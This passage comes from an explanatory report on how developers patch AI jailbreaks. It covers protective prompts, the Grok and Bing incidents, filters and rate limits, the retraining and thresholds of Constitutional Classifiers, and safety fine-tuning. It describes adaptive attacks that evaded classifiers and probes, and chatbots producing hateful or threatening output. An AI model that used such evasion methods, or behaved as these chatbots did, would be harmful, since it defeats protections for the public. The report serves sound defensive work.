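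*PsychoSafe* (2026) found a smaller gain when it tested requests framed with various kinds of persuasion. A protective prompt cut compliance with harmful requests from 59.3% to 46.2% for the most effective kind, and from 49.4% to 42.4% for requests that misrepresented their purpose. With only the prompt in place, the model complied with an average of 19.0% of all the altered requests, while a version fine-tuned for the same purpose complied with none.

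In these two studies, the attacks stayed the same after the researchers added the prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, instead let the attack adapt to each safeguard. They used 100 harmful requests and an automated search that rewrote prompts over 30 generations. Against Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly protected open model, the search succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard, and adding a system prompt that encouraged refusal made no measurable difference. Vicuna is years old and follows instructions much less reliably than current models, so this result doesn't show that protective prompts are useless on a frontier model.

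### How one line can change unrelated behaviour

A system prompt change affects every conversation, including the vast majority that have nothing to do with the bypass. Anthropic learned how hard the effects are to foresee when it added a line to Claude Code's prompt on 16 April 2026 to make the model less wordy. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100 words. Anthropic shipped it after weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

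Users had been complaining about Claude Code's quality since before that change, and Anthropic was already investigating. Staff removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed that one line caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April. No bypass or safeguard was involved, but a protective instruction could reduce quality in the same way.

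Anthropic now runs a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It has also promised a waiting period and a gradual rollout for any change that might make the model less capable. These precautions are sensible for a change in writing style, but during an active bypass a gradual rollout leaves some conversations unprotected, so a developer may have to deploy first and do most of the testing afterwards.

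### The Grok cases of 2025

The best-documented prompt failures concern Grok, which answers users publicly on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt without authorisation to make it give a specific response on a political topic, according to xAI's statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Grok then kept bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever edited the prompt had bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised to introduce stricter reviews, set up a 24-hour monitoring team and publish Grok's prompts. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for another episode in February.

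The July failure came from an authorised update. Late on 7 July, xAI changed code that fed instructions to Grok, and the change unexpectedly restored a set of deprecated instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok then praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

To find the cause, xAI removed and varied parts of the prompt. It blamed three passages, which Willison (2025) reproduced from xAI's post-mortem. These were instructions to be blunt without fear of offending people, to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. If an earlier post in a thread was hateful, the instruction to match its tone could override Grok's tendency to refuse, even though the passages contained no mention of Hitler and no instruction to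 ignore safeguards.

Observers suspected the system prompt even before xAI published its post-mortem. The programmer Ian Bicking thought it credulous to blame a prompt update alone. In a comment Willison quoted at the time, he pointed out that a small prompt change can't push other models into racism and Nazism. xAI's tests may well have identified the right lines in the prompt, but a model with stronger refusal training would probably have resisted them. Relying on a system prompt for safety is riskier when little else protects the model, because one bad edit can remove most of the protection.

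The May fault came from someone with access to the prompt and the July fault came from xAI's own update, so neither incident was a jailbreak. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and some users may have provoked it deliberately, but any who did were exploiting a weakness that xAI had just introduced.

xAI soon used the prompt to fix another problem that involved no jailbreak. Users found that Grok 4 often looked up Musk's posts on X before answering controversial questions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes an early revision of the prompt that said this was not the desired policy and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". By 15 July, xAI had added a line requiring answers to come from Grok's independent analysis.

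A second instruction dealt with users who asked for Grok's surname. Grok didn't have one, so it searched the web and found a meme about its own earlier behaviour. xAI told it not to search for information about its identity and later added "even when asked" (Willison, 2025), presumably because the first wording had left a gap.

A New York Times analysis separated the effect of Grok's system prompts from the effect of its training. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through its API, using the different system prompts xAI had used over time. By 11 July, the prompt changes had moved answers to the right on more than half of the questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left, so repeated prompt changes didn't fully override the model's training. After a bypass, a developer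 can run the old and new prompts on the same model in this way to measure what an edit changed.

### Pattern filters and lower thresholds

A pattern filter blocks any message that contains a listed string or matches a simple rule about its form. Staff can add an entry as soon as they have the bypass prompt, and deployment takes minutes on a system that already has a filter. The filter is useful when many people are copying a prompt word for word as it spreads online. It fails as soon as someone rewords the prompt, and it can block a researcher or journalist who is only quoting it.

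xAI may have used a filter like this on Grok 4. After the model stopped answering the nerve-agent request, quick tests by the author of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* suggested that the system was blocking some words in users' messages. The author also observed that blocking direct requests is much easier than stopping experienced or persistent users.

More elaborate filters screen for unnatural-looking prompts, since some automated attacks produce gibberish. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested two such filters against an attack that searched for prompts built from fluent sentences, and neither filter measurably reduced the attack's success.

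A classifier's threshold is usually a number in a configuration file, so the developer can lower it almost as quickly as it can add a string to a filter. Lowering it blocks any bypass that scored a little below the old threshold, but also causes more false positives. It won't help if the attack gives a harmful request a very low score.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found an example of this in a classifier that read the activations of a middle layer of the model. When there was no attack, it scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 93% of the time. It blocked none of the attacked prompts, because the attack had moved their scores into the range of harmless ones. A threshold low enough to catch them would also have blocked many harmless requests.

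### Rate limits, length limits and account suspensions

Rate limits cap how many requests an account can make in a given period. Hosted services generally have them already, so tightening them requires only a configuration change. A lower cap slows down automated searches for a new bypass and makes it harder to extract harmful material in bulk. It does little against someone who already has a working prompt and needs only a few answers.

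Even an attacker who is still searching for a bypass may not need many attempts. In tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed, the main attack tried up to 24 prompts in each of its 30 generations and got past a dedicated safety classifier 3% of the time. A second attack, in which another model rewrote its own prompts, had a thirtieth of the search budget but succeeded 19% of the time. A strict cap on attempts might have stopped the first attack but left the more dangerous second one largely unaffected. Attackers can also spread their requests over several accounts.

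Length limits restrict the size of a message or the number of turns in a conversation. They help when a technique depends on gradually steering a long exchange. Soon after Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine, the chatbot professed love for a journalist and threatened other users during long conversations. On 17 February 2023, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, explaining that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. It began relaxing the limits within days.

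Bing's problem was also mostly a safeguard failure without a jailbreak, since a long enough conversation could set it off. The cap contained the problem without retraining, but it also ended harmless conversations after five turns. A limit that strict would make many current products useless, because people now give models tasks that take hours and hundreds of steps. A developer could still limit its chat app but not its coding agent, though attackers might then switch to the agent.

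Suspending an account takes effect almost immediately once staff have identified it, and it doesn't affect other accounts. It is most useful when only one person or a small group knows the technique. If the prompt is public, anyone else can use it. A suspended user may also be able to open a new account. On the API, a single account may belong to a company with thousands of customers, and suspending it would cut them all off. The developer might instead ask the company to block the user responsible, but this takes longer and depends on the company's cooperation.

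### When to remove a stopgap

The developer should remove a stopgap, such as an added instruction or filter, once the lasting fix works without it. It has to test this with the stopgap switched off, in a copy of the system that the public can't reach. Otherwise a successful test might only show that the stopgap works, and removing it could reopen the bypass. Sometimes a stopgap is inadequate and the developer replaces it with a stronger measure, as when OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt in April 2025 shortly before rolling the model back.

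Developers have an incentive to leave old measures in place, because nobody wants to be responsible for removing one that was still needed. Each measure may seem to have only minor drawbacks, but these can add up in ways that are hard to predict. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from separate measurements that their seven safeguards together would refuse 60% of a set of harmless prompts resembling harmful ones, but when they ran all seven together, the safeguards refused 83%.

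Old instructions can also make newer models perform worse. The Claude Code team removed about 80% of its system prompt for its most capable models, partly because it constrained them too much, but kept the full version for older models. Willison found similar advice in OpenAI's guidance for GPT-5.6. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding tests, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and used 41–66% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes). These figures concern general instructions, so a developer can't assume that a safety rule is equally dispensable, but it can retest each rule whenever it releases a new model.

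Switching an instruction off isn't always enough. The instructions behind Grok's July failure were deprecated but still in xAI's code, where an unrelated update could reactivate them. After the incident, xAI deleted the old code and restructured the system around it.

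## Retraining input and output classifiers

A classifier retrained on variants of a bypass may also block versions that no attacker has tried yet, because it can learn what the variants have in common. A pattern filter blocks only the wording that staff put into it. Retraining the classifier doesn't change the main model's answers to requests that the classifier lets through.

Training a new classifier can take much less time than deploying it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the company's protections against help with weapons of mass destruction, gives 30–40 minutes for creating a new classifier and one to two hours for evaluating it. Deployment could add days. Anthropic expected that it could often resolve a bypass within 1–10 days by adjusting its classifiers, but it allowed weeks or months for attacks that exposed a fundamental weakness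 and required a new kind of defence.

### Deciding what to block and collecting examples

Retraining starts with a written description of what the classifier should block and allow, which Anthropic calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* includes one for chemical weapons. It lists acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals as harmful, and topics such as common medicines, cleaning products and school chemistry as harmless.

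After a bypass, staff can compare the reported output with the classifier's rules. If the rules already prohibit the output, the classifier needs more examples of it. If the rules permit the output or don't mention it, staff have to change the rules before retraining, because they use them to generate and label the training data. The four categories of cyber request for Fable 5 serve the same purpose as these rules, and Anthropic says it may add items to the prohibited category or remove them over time.

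Staff then gather examples of the bypass from reports, red-team transcripts and stored conversations. A monitoring system that runs after the model has answered can be slower and more accurate than a classifier that must decide while the user waits. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic uses. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation, and the model outputs the type of possible harm, whether it refused, and a priority score for human review. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

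On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-positive rate. Because the benchmark is another automated judge, these figures don't include any harm that both systems missed. Anthropic says the method revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified and helped improve its other classifiers. A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking requests, but it is tolerable for choosing which conversations to review.

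*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can tamper with the reports a developer uses for retraining, so staff need to screen those reports first.

### Generating variants and harmless look-alikes

A handful of reports is too little to train on, so staff use a language model to write more examples. They give it a reported example and ask for prompts that apply the same approach to other prohibited requests. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) calls this jailbreak proliferation. For similar work, Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, which it has trained to be helpful but not to refuse. Anthropic then paraphrases, translates and otherwise transforms the results to make them more varied.

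Peng and colleagues found many generated prompts that were useless because they had lost the original technique or no longer asked for the intended content. Training on poor attack examples can make a classifier worse, according to *Constitutional Classifiers*, which recommends checking that each example gets a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. Staff also have to remove refusals and off-topic answers, or the classifier will learn to treat them as harmful.

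The training set also needs harmless examples, and some of them should resemble the attacks. Otherwise the classifier may learn a superficial feature, such as a technical term that appears in most of the attacks, and block everyone who uses it. Anthropic's harmless list for chemistry includes phrases with wording similar to the weapons rules, such as purifying natural gas, scaling up agricultural production and developing a release system for a computer program. A classifier trained on these can't rely on "purify" or "scale up" as a sign of danger.

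The look-alikes closest to the boundary between harmless and harmful requests are the most instructive for a classifier, but they are also the hardest to label. People may reasonably disagree about which side an example belongs on, and inconsistent labels make training less effective. Anthropic's researchers advise keeping generated harmless queries away from the boundary for this reason, but they also suggest that carefully targeted examples could teach future classifiers exactly where it lies. The two recommendations are compatible if an expert checks the borderline cases, which takes time that a developer may not have during an active bypass.

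### How much a classifier can learn from one example

Peng and colleagues built RapidResponseBench in 2024 to measure how well a defence blocks a jailbreak strategy after observing a few successful uses of it. They used six published strategies and three language models (GPT-4o and small models from Meta and Mistral). Each model had an input classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2. They generated 1,000 variants for each strategy and compared five ways of using them.

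| Method | How it used the examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | The researchers trained the input classifier on the attacks, their variants and an equal number of harmless requests | It gave the largest reductions in attack success and the smallest rise in refusals |
| Pattern filter | A language model wrote text-matching rules and revised them if they missed the attack or caught harmless prompts | It did very well on familiar attacks but much less well on altered ones |
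| Embedding classifier | Software turned each prompt into a list of numbers representing its content, and a simple statistical model sorted the lists | It also lost much of its effectiveness on altered attacks |
| Classifier with examples | The system put the five most similar known attacks into the input classifier's prompt | It coped with altered attacks better than the pattern filter did |
| Protective text | A language model wrote a reminder to append to the user's prompt | It sometimes did better on altered attacks, but gained little from extra variants |

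With only one observed example of each strategy, the fine-tuned classifier cut the success rate of familiar attacks by an average of 99.6% and that of unfamiliar ones by an average of 93.6%. Most of the methods improved with more examples, up to the maximum tested of 25 per strategy.

The generated variants accounted for much of the gain. When the researchers trained the classifier on the observed examples alone, repeated to fill the training set, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time on average. With the full 1,000 variants per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Using a stronger model to write the variants helped less. Going from the weakest model to the strongest reduced attack success by roughly 40%, though some steps in between increased it.

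The "unfamiliar" attacks were new versions of the same six strategies, so the 15-fold reduction is not evidence that retraining stops a different kind of technique. No attacker studied the retrained classifier and looked for a way around it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people who know how a developer responds could design attacks to exploit that response. The small measured rise in refusals may also be slightly too low, because the harmless requests for training and testing both came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

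Anthropic later tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from its own red-teaming. It split them by date, generated variants from the earlier half, trained on those variants and tested on the later half. Attack success fell from 11% to 0.53%, Anthropic reported in 2025. This is a more realistic test because the later prompts came from people who were still inventing attacks. But they were trying to beat the old classifier, so the result doesn't show how they would have responded to the new one.

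The retraining also raised the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, probably because the classifier had started to block more general biology. Anthropic expected that adding harmless examples of advanced biology would reduce the problem.

Even an effective retraining method only helps after someone has noticed the bypass. Peng and colleagues consider retraining most suitable when each harmful answer does limited damage and an attacker needs many of them, because the developer then has time to respond. If a single answer can cause serious harm, the developer needs stronger protection beforehand.

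### What each kind of classifier can detect

Before retraining, staff need to know which classifier missed the bypass and whether it received enough information to catch it. More training examples won't help much if the evidence of harm is in text the classifier never receives.

**Input classifiers** can block a request before the user receives anything, but they can miss one whose parts look harmless until the model puts them together. Because they check only the input, they may also block a question the model would have answered safely.

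**Output classifiers** can catch plainly harmful content no matter how the attacker obtained it, but may miss an answer that makes sense only when read with the question. They can also stop an answer too late. In a test on about 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the first Constitutional Classifiers blocked 96.7%, but in 1.17% of attempts the user would already have received harmful information by the time the output stopped.

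**Exchange classifiers** make both kinds of disguise harder. The second *Constitutional Classifiers* paper, from January 2026, compares an exchange classifier with separate input and output classifiers. Testers found 13 high-risk bypasses in 695,000 queries to the separate classifiers and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. A bypass counted as high-risk if it drew out answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

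Two bypasses is a very small number to base a rate on. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about four in the same number of queries. The time testers needed is further evidence of an improvement. The only technique that got answers to all eight questions past the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find, while the four that did so past the separate classifiers took an average of 27 hours. The exchange classifier also used 50% more computing power, because a larger model read the answers.

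Probes are simple classifiers that read the model's activations. They need almost no extra computing power because the model already computes the activations. In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, a probe performed nearly as well as an external classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it was more likely than external classifiers to flag harmless scientific requests. Mistakes overlapped less between the probe and an external classifier than between two external classifiers, so combining the two kinds blocked more attacks than either did alone.

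Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker has less control over a model's internal state than over its final answer. But Alotaibi and Ahmed's attack got every prompt past a classifier that read a middle layer. Anthropic's probe, however, read all the layers and did worse when it read fewer. It was also tested against fixed attacks, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed used a search that adapted to the safeguard. A developer should therefore be cautious about relying on a probe by itself.

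A classifier that can stop an answer partway through has to give a score after every token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two answers start with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%.

When training the probe, Anthropic's researchers weighted each position in the text in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the probe's score at that position and τ is a constant set to 1. Positions that the probe scores as harmless then have little influence on training, while confident false alarms have a lot. The researchers also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word wouldn't stop an answer. The probe let through the most attacks when they left out both measures.

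### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first prototype gave strong protection but would have refused too many requests to be deployed. The company invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 took part actively, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Nobody found a technique that made the model answer all ten target questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai.

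The researchers then expanded the list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds, varied the training data in more ways and switched to a smaller classifier model. On a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks, the new classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. The refusal figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals.

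In a public challenge against early classifiers for chemical weapons, 339 people got an answer to the first of eight questions, but only four got answers to all eight. Each of those four spent an estimated 33 hours or more, with an average of 50. The classifiers therefore made finding a universal bypass slow, but not impossible. Anthropic warned that its production classifiers might be less robust because they were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests.

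The January 2026 version combines a probe with an exchange classifier. The probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the larger classifier. The system then adds the two scores, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. In a month of traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%. The probe can have many more false alarms than would be acceptable in a classifier that blocks users directly, because the exchanges it flags get a second check rather than a refusal.

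The researchers tested this system against three others, including their own version of the older design.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | High-risk bypasses per 1,000 test queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design with separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers, with a cheap one screening for a better one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
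| Probe followed by an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system uses about one-fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier alone. It adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. A developer whose classifiers are cheap to run can more easily afford to add another after a bypass.

Anthropic describes the refusal rate as 87% lower than the original system's 0.38%. The reduction is much smaller compared with the older design in the table, and two of the intermediate systems refused slightly fewer requests than the final one. The researchers evidently accepted a few more refusals for lower costs and, probably, better protection.

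The final system probably has a lower rate of high-risk bypasses than the exchange classifier, but testers found only one such bypass in about 198,000 attempts and more than 1,700 hours. A second would have doubled the rate to 0.0101 per thousand attempts, which is worse than the exchange classifier's. No tester found a technique that worked on all eight questions. Nobody found one for the cascade of two exchange classifiers during its bounty programme either, but experts outside the programme later found universal bypasses of it, with considerable effort and automated tools.

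### Setting the threshold

A trained classifier produces a score, and the developer must choose the score at which to block. For the first Constitutional Classifiers, the researchers tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives. These limits included a rise of at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a benchmark for needless refusals.

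A small change in a classifier's threshold can affect many users. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and its classifier blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones, or about 5,000. Staff lower the threshold to catch a new bypass, and the false-positive rate rises to 0.15%, so the classifier blocks about 15,000 harmless requests a day, 10,000 more than before.

Suppose also that 100 of the 10 million requests are harmful and that the classifier catches 99 of them. Then only 99 of its 15,099 blocks, or about 0.7%, are correct, even though it lets through 99.85% of the harmless requests. At the old false-positive rate, the same 99 catches would have made up about 2% of the blocks. Correct blocks are a small share at either rate because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one.

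A single block isn't good evidence that a user has bad intentions, so automatic suspensions after one block would mostly punish innocent people. The developer also has to compare the extra harmful requests a lower threshold catches with the extra harmless ones it blocks. If lowering the threshold raised the number of harmful requests caught from 90 to 99, it would block about 1,100 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one caught. That might be reasonable for requests for help with a chemical weapon but not for help with a minor scam. Sending blocked requests to a less capable model reduces the harm of false positives, since the user still gets an answer.

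False positives also affect some users more than others, which an average rate doesn't show. The first Constitutional Classifiers had a more noticeable effect on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and Anthropic's rapid retraining had an especially bad effect on advanced biology questions. A toxicologist may see several false positives a day, even if a student who asks for help with an essay never sees one.

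Some false positives result from a deliberate safety margin. Anthropic explains that, with the margin, a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. This provides some protection against the classifier's errors, because it will still block a harmful request that it scores somewhat too low. Anthropic set a larger margin for Fable 5's cyber classifiers than for its earlier models, and the classifier it trained after the Amazon report flagged routine coding and debugging more often.

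Better training can reduce the accidental false positives, but the deliberate ones remain until the developer narrows the margin. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic loosened these safeguards in August 2026 but kept blocking dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. In June, an Anthropic spokesperson warned in a statement to Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined a set of Fable 5's classifiers to respond to new threats.

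How many misses a developer can accept depends partly on how many answers an attacker needs. *Constitutional Classifiers* illustrates this with a weapons project that has 50 steps, all of which must succeed. The attacker has a 95% chance of completing a step with a fully detailed answer and a 50% chance with half the detail. If the safeguards let through a fully detailed answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one the rest of the time, the average chance per step falls to 77%. Over 50 steps, the chance of success in the paper's simulation falls by a median factor of about 100,000.

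That figure assumes the steps are independent and equally hard, and the researchers present it only as an illustration. A real attacker could notice that a step had failed and ask again. The calculation also doesn't apply to a cyberattack that needs just one working exploit, where a classifier that sometimes fails may be little better than none.

### Running silently and releasing

Public datasets only roughly predict how a classifier will behave in a product. Anthropic's researchers set their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but the first three systems in the table above refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production queries. A developer can get a better estimate from a shadow deployment, in which the new classifier scores every live request while the old one still determines what gets blocked.

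Staff can then read the cases in which the old and new classifiers disagree. Requests that only the new classifier would block include newly caught attacks and new false positives. Requests that only the old one would block include corrected false positives, but may also include attacks that the new classifier now misses. This second group is easy to neglect when staff are focused on the latest bypass.

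Anthropic ran its 2026 system silently for a month, which would be much too long while people are using a bypass. A shorter trial can still catch a serious problem. At 10 million requests a day, an hour of traffic contains about 417,000 requests. A classifier that blocked 0.05% of them would produce about 208 blocks, and one that blocked 0.15% about 625, a difference staff would notice quickly. An hour isn't enough to find effects on small groups of users or people in other time zones, so staff would have to keep checking after release.

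The delay matters because the old classifier remains vulnerable throughout the trial. In 2025, Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal bypasses of its weapons safeguards would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That depended on such bypasses being hard to find and on repairs being fast. A developer that needed ten days for each repair could exceed that rate even if new bypasses appeared only once a month.

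A flaw in the surrounding software can let harmful text through even when the classifier flags it. During the first test of Constitutional Classifiers, one participant seemed to have found a universal bypass. Anthropic discovered that the output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but an implementation error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. Retraining would not have fixed this error, so staff should check the classifier's recorded score for a reported bypass before collecting training examples.

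## Fine-tuning the model against the bypass

Retraining a classifier leaves the model behind it unchanged, so any variant of the bypass that gets past the classifier can still work. Fine-tuning trains the existing model further on a selected set of examples to make it less likely to comply. This is slower than retraining a classifier, and it can also change the answers given to users who have nothing to do with the bypass.

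### Building the training set

Staff need bypass prompts paired with the responses the model should have given. These responses can come from the model itself, because many bypasses add misleading text to a request that the model would refuse without that text. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded how Google's models refused plain requests, then trained the models to give the same responses when jailbreak text surrounded those requests.

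This works only if the model handles the plain request well, so the researchers dropped any request it didn't refuse. A developer could instead reuse refusals from older models, but outdated responses can damage the new one. The same researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to stop agreeing with users' mistakes. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when the target answers came from the much older GPT-3.5, but only to 89.1% when the model wrote them itself.

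Some bypass prompts are more useful for training than others. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) drew 64 responses from a model to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts and had three classifiers vote on which responses were harmful. They discarded prompts that never worked, since there was nothing to correct, and the few that always worked, since there was no safe response to copy. For Meta's Llama-3-8B, this left 2,388 prompts, and they trained the model on the half that worked most often.

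As with a classifier, the training set also needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, here paired with helpful answers, or the model will refuse too much (over-refusal). *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracted the cues in harmful training prompts that a model learns to associate with refusing, and generated harmless requests around them. Models trained on these requests balanced safety and helpfulness much better than models trained on Alpaca, a generic collection of instructions. Developers also add general data, such as ordinary questions and coding tasks, to preserve the model's other skills.

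A very narrow set of bypass prompts has the opposite problem. *Patcher* (2026), which studies backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model), reports that fine-tuning typically suppresses the one reported instance while the trigger keeps working in other contexts. A model trained on a single jailbreak prompt could overfit in the same way, even though a jailbreak isn't a planted trigger, so staff generate variants, as they do for a classifier.

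### Training all the weights or a small add-on

The developer can either update all the weights, or freeze them and train a small module that modifies their effect. A common choice is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Where a layer multiplies its input by a large matrix W, LoRA uses W + BA, and training changes only the thin matrices B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B and A together contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many.

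*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) used an even smaller add-on, 50 trained vectors placed before the user's input. They act much like an extra instruction, but training sets their values directly, so they needn't correspond to any words. On Llama-2-7B, this patch added 0.003% to the model's parameters and cut toxic output by 69%, compared with 73% for a LoRA module about 200 times larger. Training took 1.7 hours, compared with 2.3 for LoRA. The main saving came when running the model, where the patch added 2.5% to the time or computation needed for an answer and LoRA added 24%.

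Small modules can protect a model against attacks that were not in their training data. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a module that rescales some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between words. After training on harmful requests with no jailbreak text, the module rejected an average of 96.4% of attacks, almost the same as after training on three families of attack. It also refused 10.3% of the prompts in an over-refusal test.

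Fixes can interfere with each other. Arif and colleagues trained a patch against toxicity that cut the toxic rate on a set of difficult prompts from 100% to 43%. When they trained the same patch further against gender bias, the toxic rate rose to 58%, even though they mixed in examples from the first task. Averaging two separately trained patches brought it back to 100%. A developer that trains a new patch for each bypass therefore has to recheck the earlier ones each time.

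### Three training objectives

The simplest objective is supervised training, which makes the desired response more likely one token at a time. For a prompt x and a desired response with tokens y₁ to yₙ, training reduces this loss:

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each token given everything before it. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 10%, it adds 2.3 to the loss, and at 90% it adds 0.1. The same formula applies to harmless requests, with a helpful answer as the target. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which making refusals about 5% of the training examples was often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. Jailbreaks can be harder to fix than plain toxic prompts.

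Preference training uses a good and a bad response to the same prompt. In its most common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer compares the model being trained with a frozen copy of the old one. If p is the probability under the new model, q the probability under the old one, g the refusal and b the harmful answer, then:

m = log[p(g | x) / q(g | x)] − log[p(b | x) / q(b | x)]

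loss = −log σ(βm), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The margin m measures how far training has shifted the model towards the refusal and away from the harmful answer, and β is a constant, often 0.1, that controls how close the new model stays to the old one. At the start the two models are identical, so m is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, m rises to 1.39 but the loss falls only to 0.63, so training keeps pushing the model in the same direction.

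DPO rewards the model for widening the gap in likelihood between the safe response and the harmful one, so training can reduce the loss by making both less likely, as long as the harmful one falls faster. This may help explain why Arif and colleagues found that DPO alone improved safety but made the text worse. Supervised training alone kept the text fluent but brought limited safety gains. They got the best results from supervised training followed by DPO.

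Both objectives use a fixed set of attacks. In adversarial training, an attacker searches for new ones as the model changes. In principle, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise the average, over harmful requests x, of the worst case over possible attacks a:

minimise over θ: average over x of [maximum over a of loss(θ; a(x), refusal)]

Nobody can check every attack, so in practice another model searches for strong ones. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025), the attacker model starts with strategies extracted from published jailbreak research. It writes attacks, the researchers train the defended model on them, and the attacker adapts to the new defences. The training still covers only attacks that the attacker can find. In *DARWIN* (2026), a new adaptive attack succeeded more than 92% of the time against models from the 2025 project and a similar one.

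### Setting the weight on safety data

Training on safety data pulls the model towards refusing, and training on general data pulls it towards answering. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives a formula for combining them:

total loss = ρ × (safety loss) + (1 − ρ) × (general loss)

The developer chooses ρ, a number between 0 and 1, which weights the safety loss, while 1 − ρ weights the general loss. Suppose a change to the model's weights would lower the safety loss by 0.2 but raise the general loss by 0.1. With ρ at 0.5, the total loss falls by 0.05, so training moves the model towards the change. If ρ is 0.2 instead, the total rises by 0.04 and training moves the model away from it. Changing the share of safety examples in the training set has much the same effect as changing ρ.

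*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a paper on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, reports an accidental change in this balance. The set of harmful prompts grew from 50 to 465 while the amount of general data stayed the same, so the general data's share fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. A developer that keeps adding bypass examples to an existing training set could easily make the same mistake.

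The team then varied only the share of general data. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9% as the share rose from 10% to 50%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 34 prompts, so the increase at 60% is probably two extra refusals. Safety on unseen prompts began to weaken at 40%, but over-refusal was lowest at 50%, so no single mix was best for both.

More safety data doesn't always make a model safer. *DataRx* (2026) reports that raising the share of one safety dataset sometimes increased attack success, possibly because the model had overfitted to the few kinds of risk the dataset covered. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), a search over different amounts led to a mix of 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 examples meant to prevent over-refusal. That ratio may not suit another model or bypass, so developers have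 to run a similar search.

### What patching experiments found

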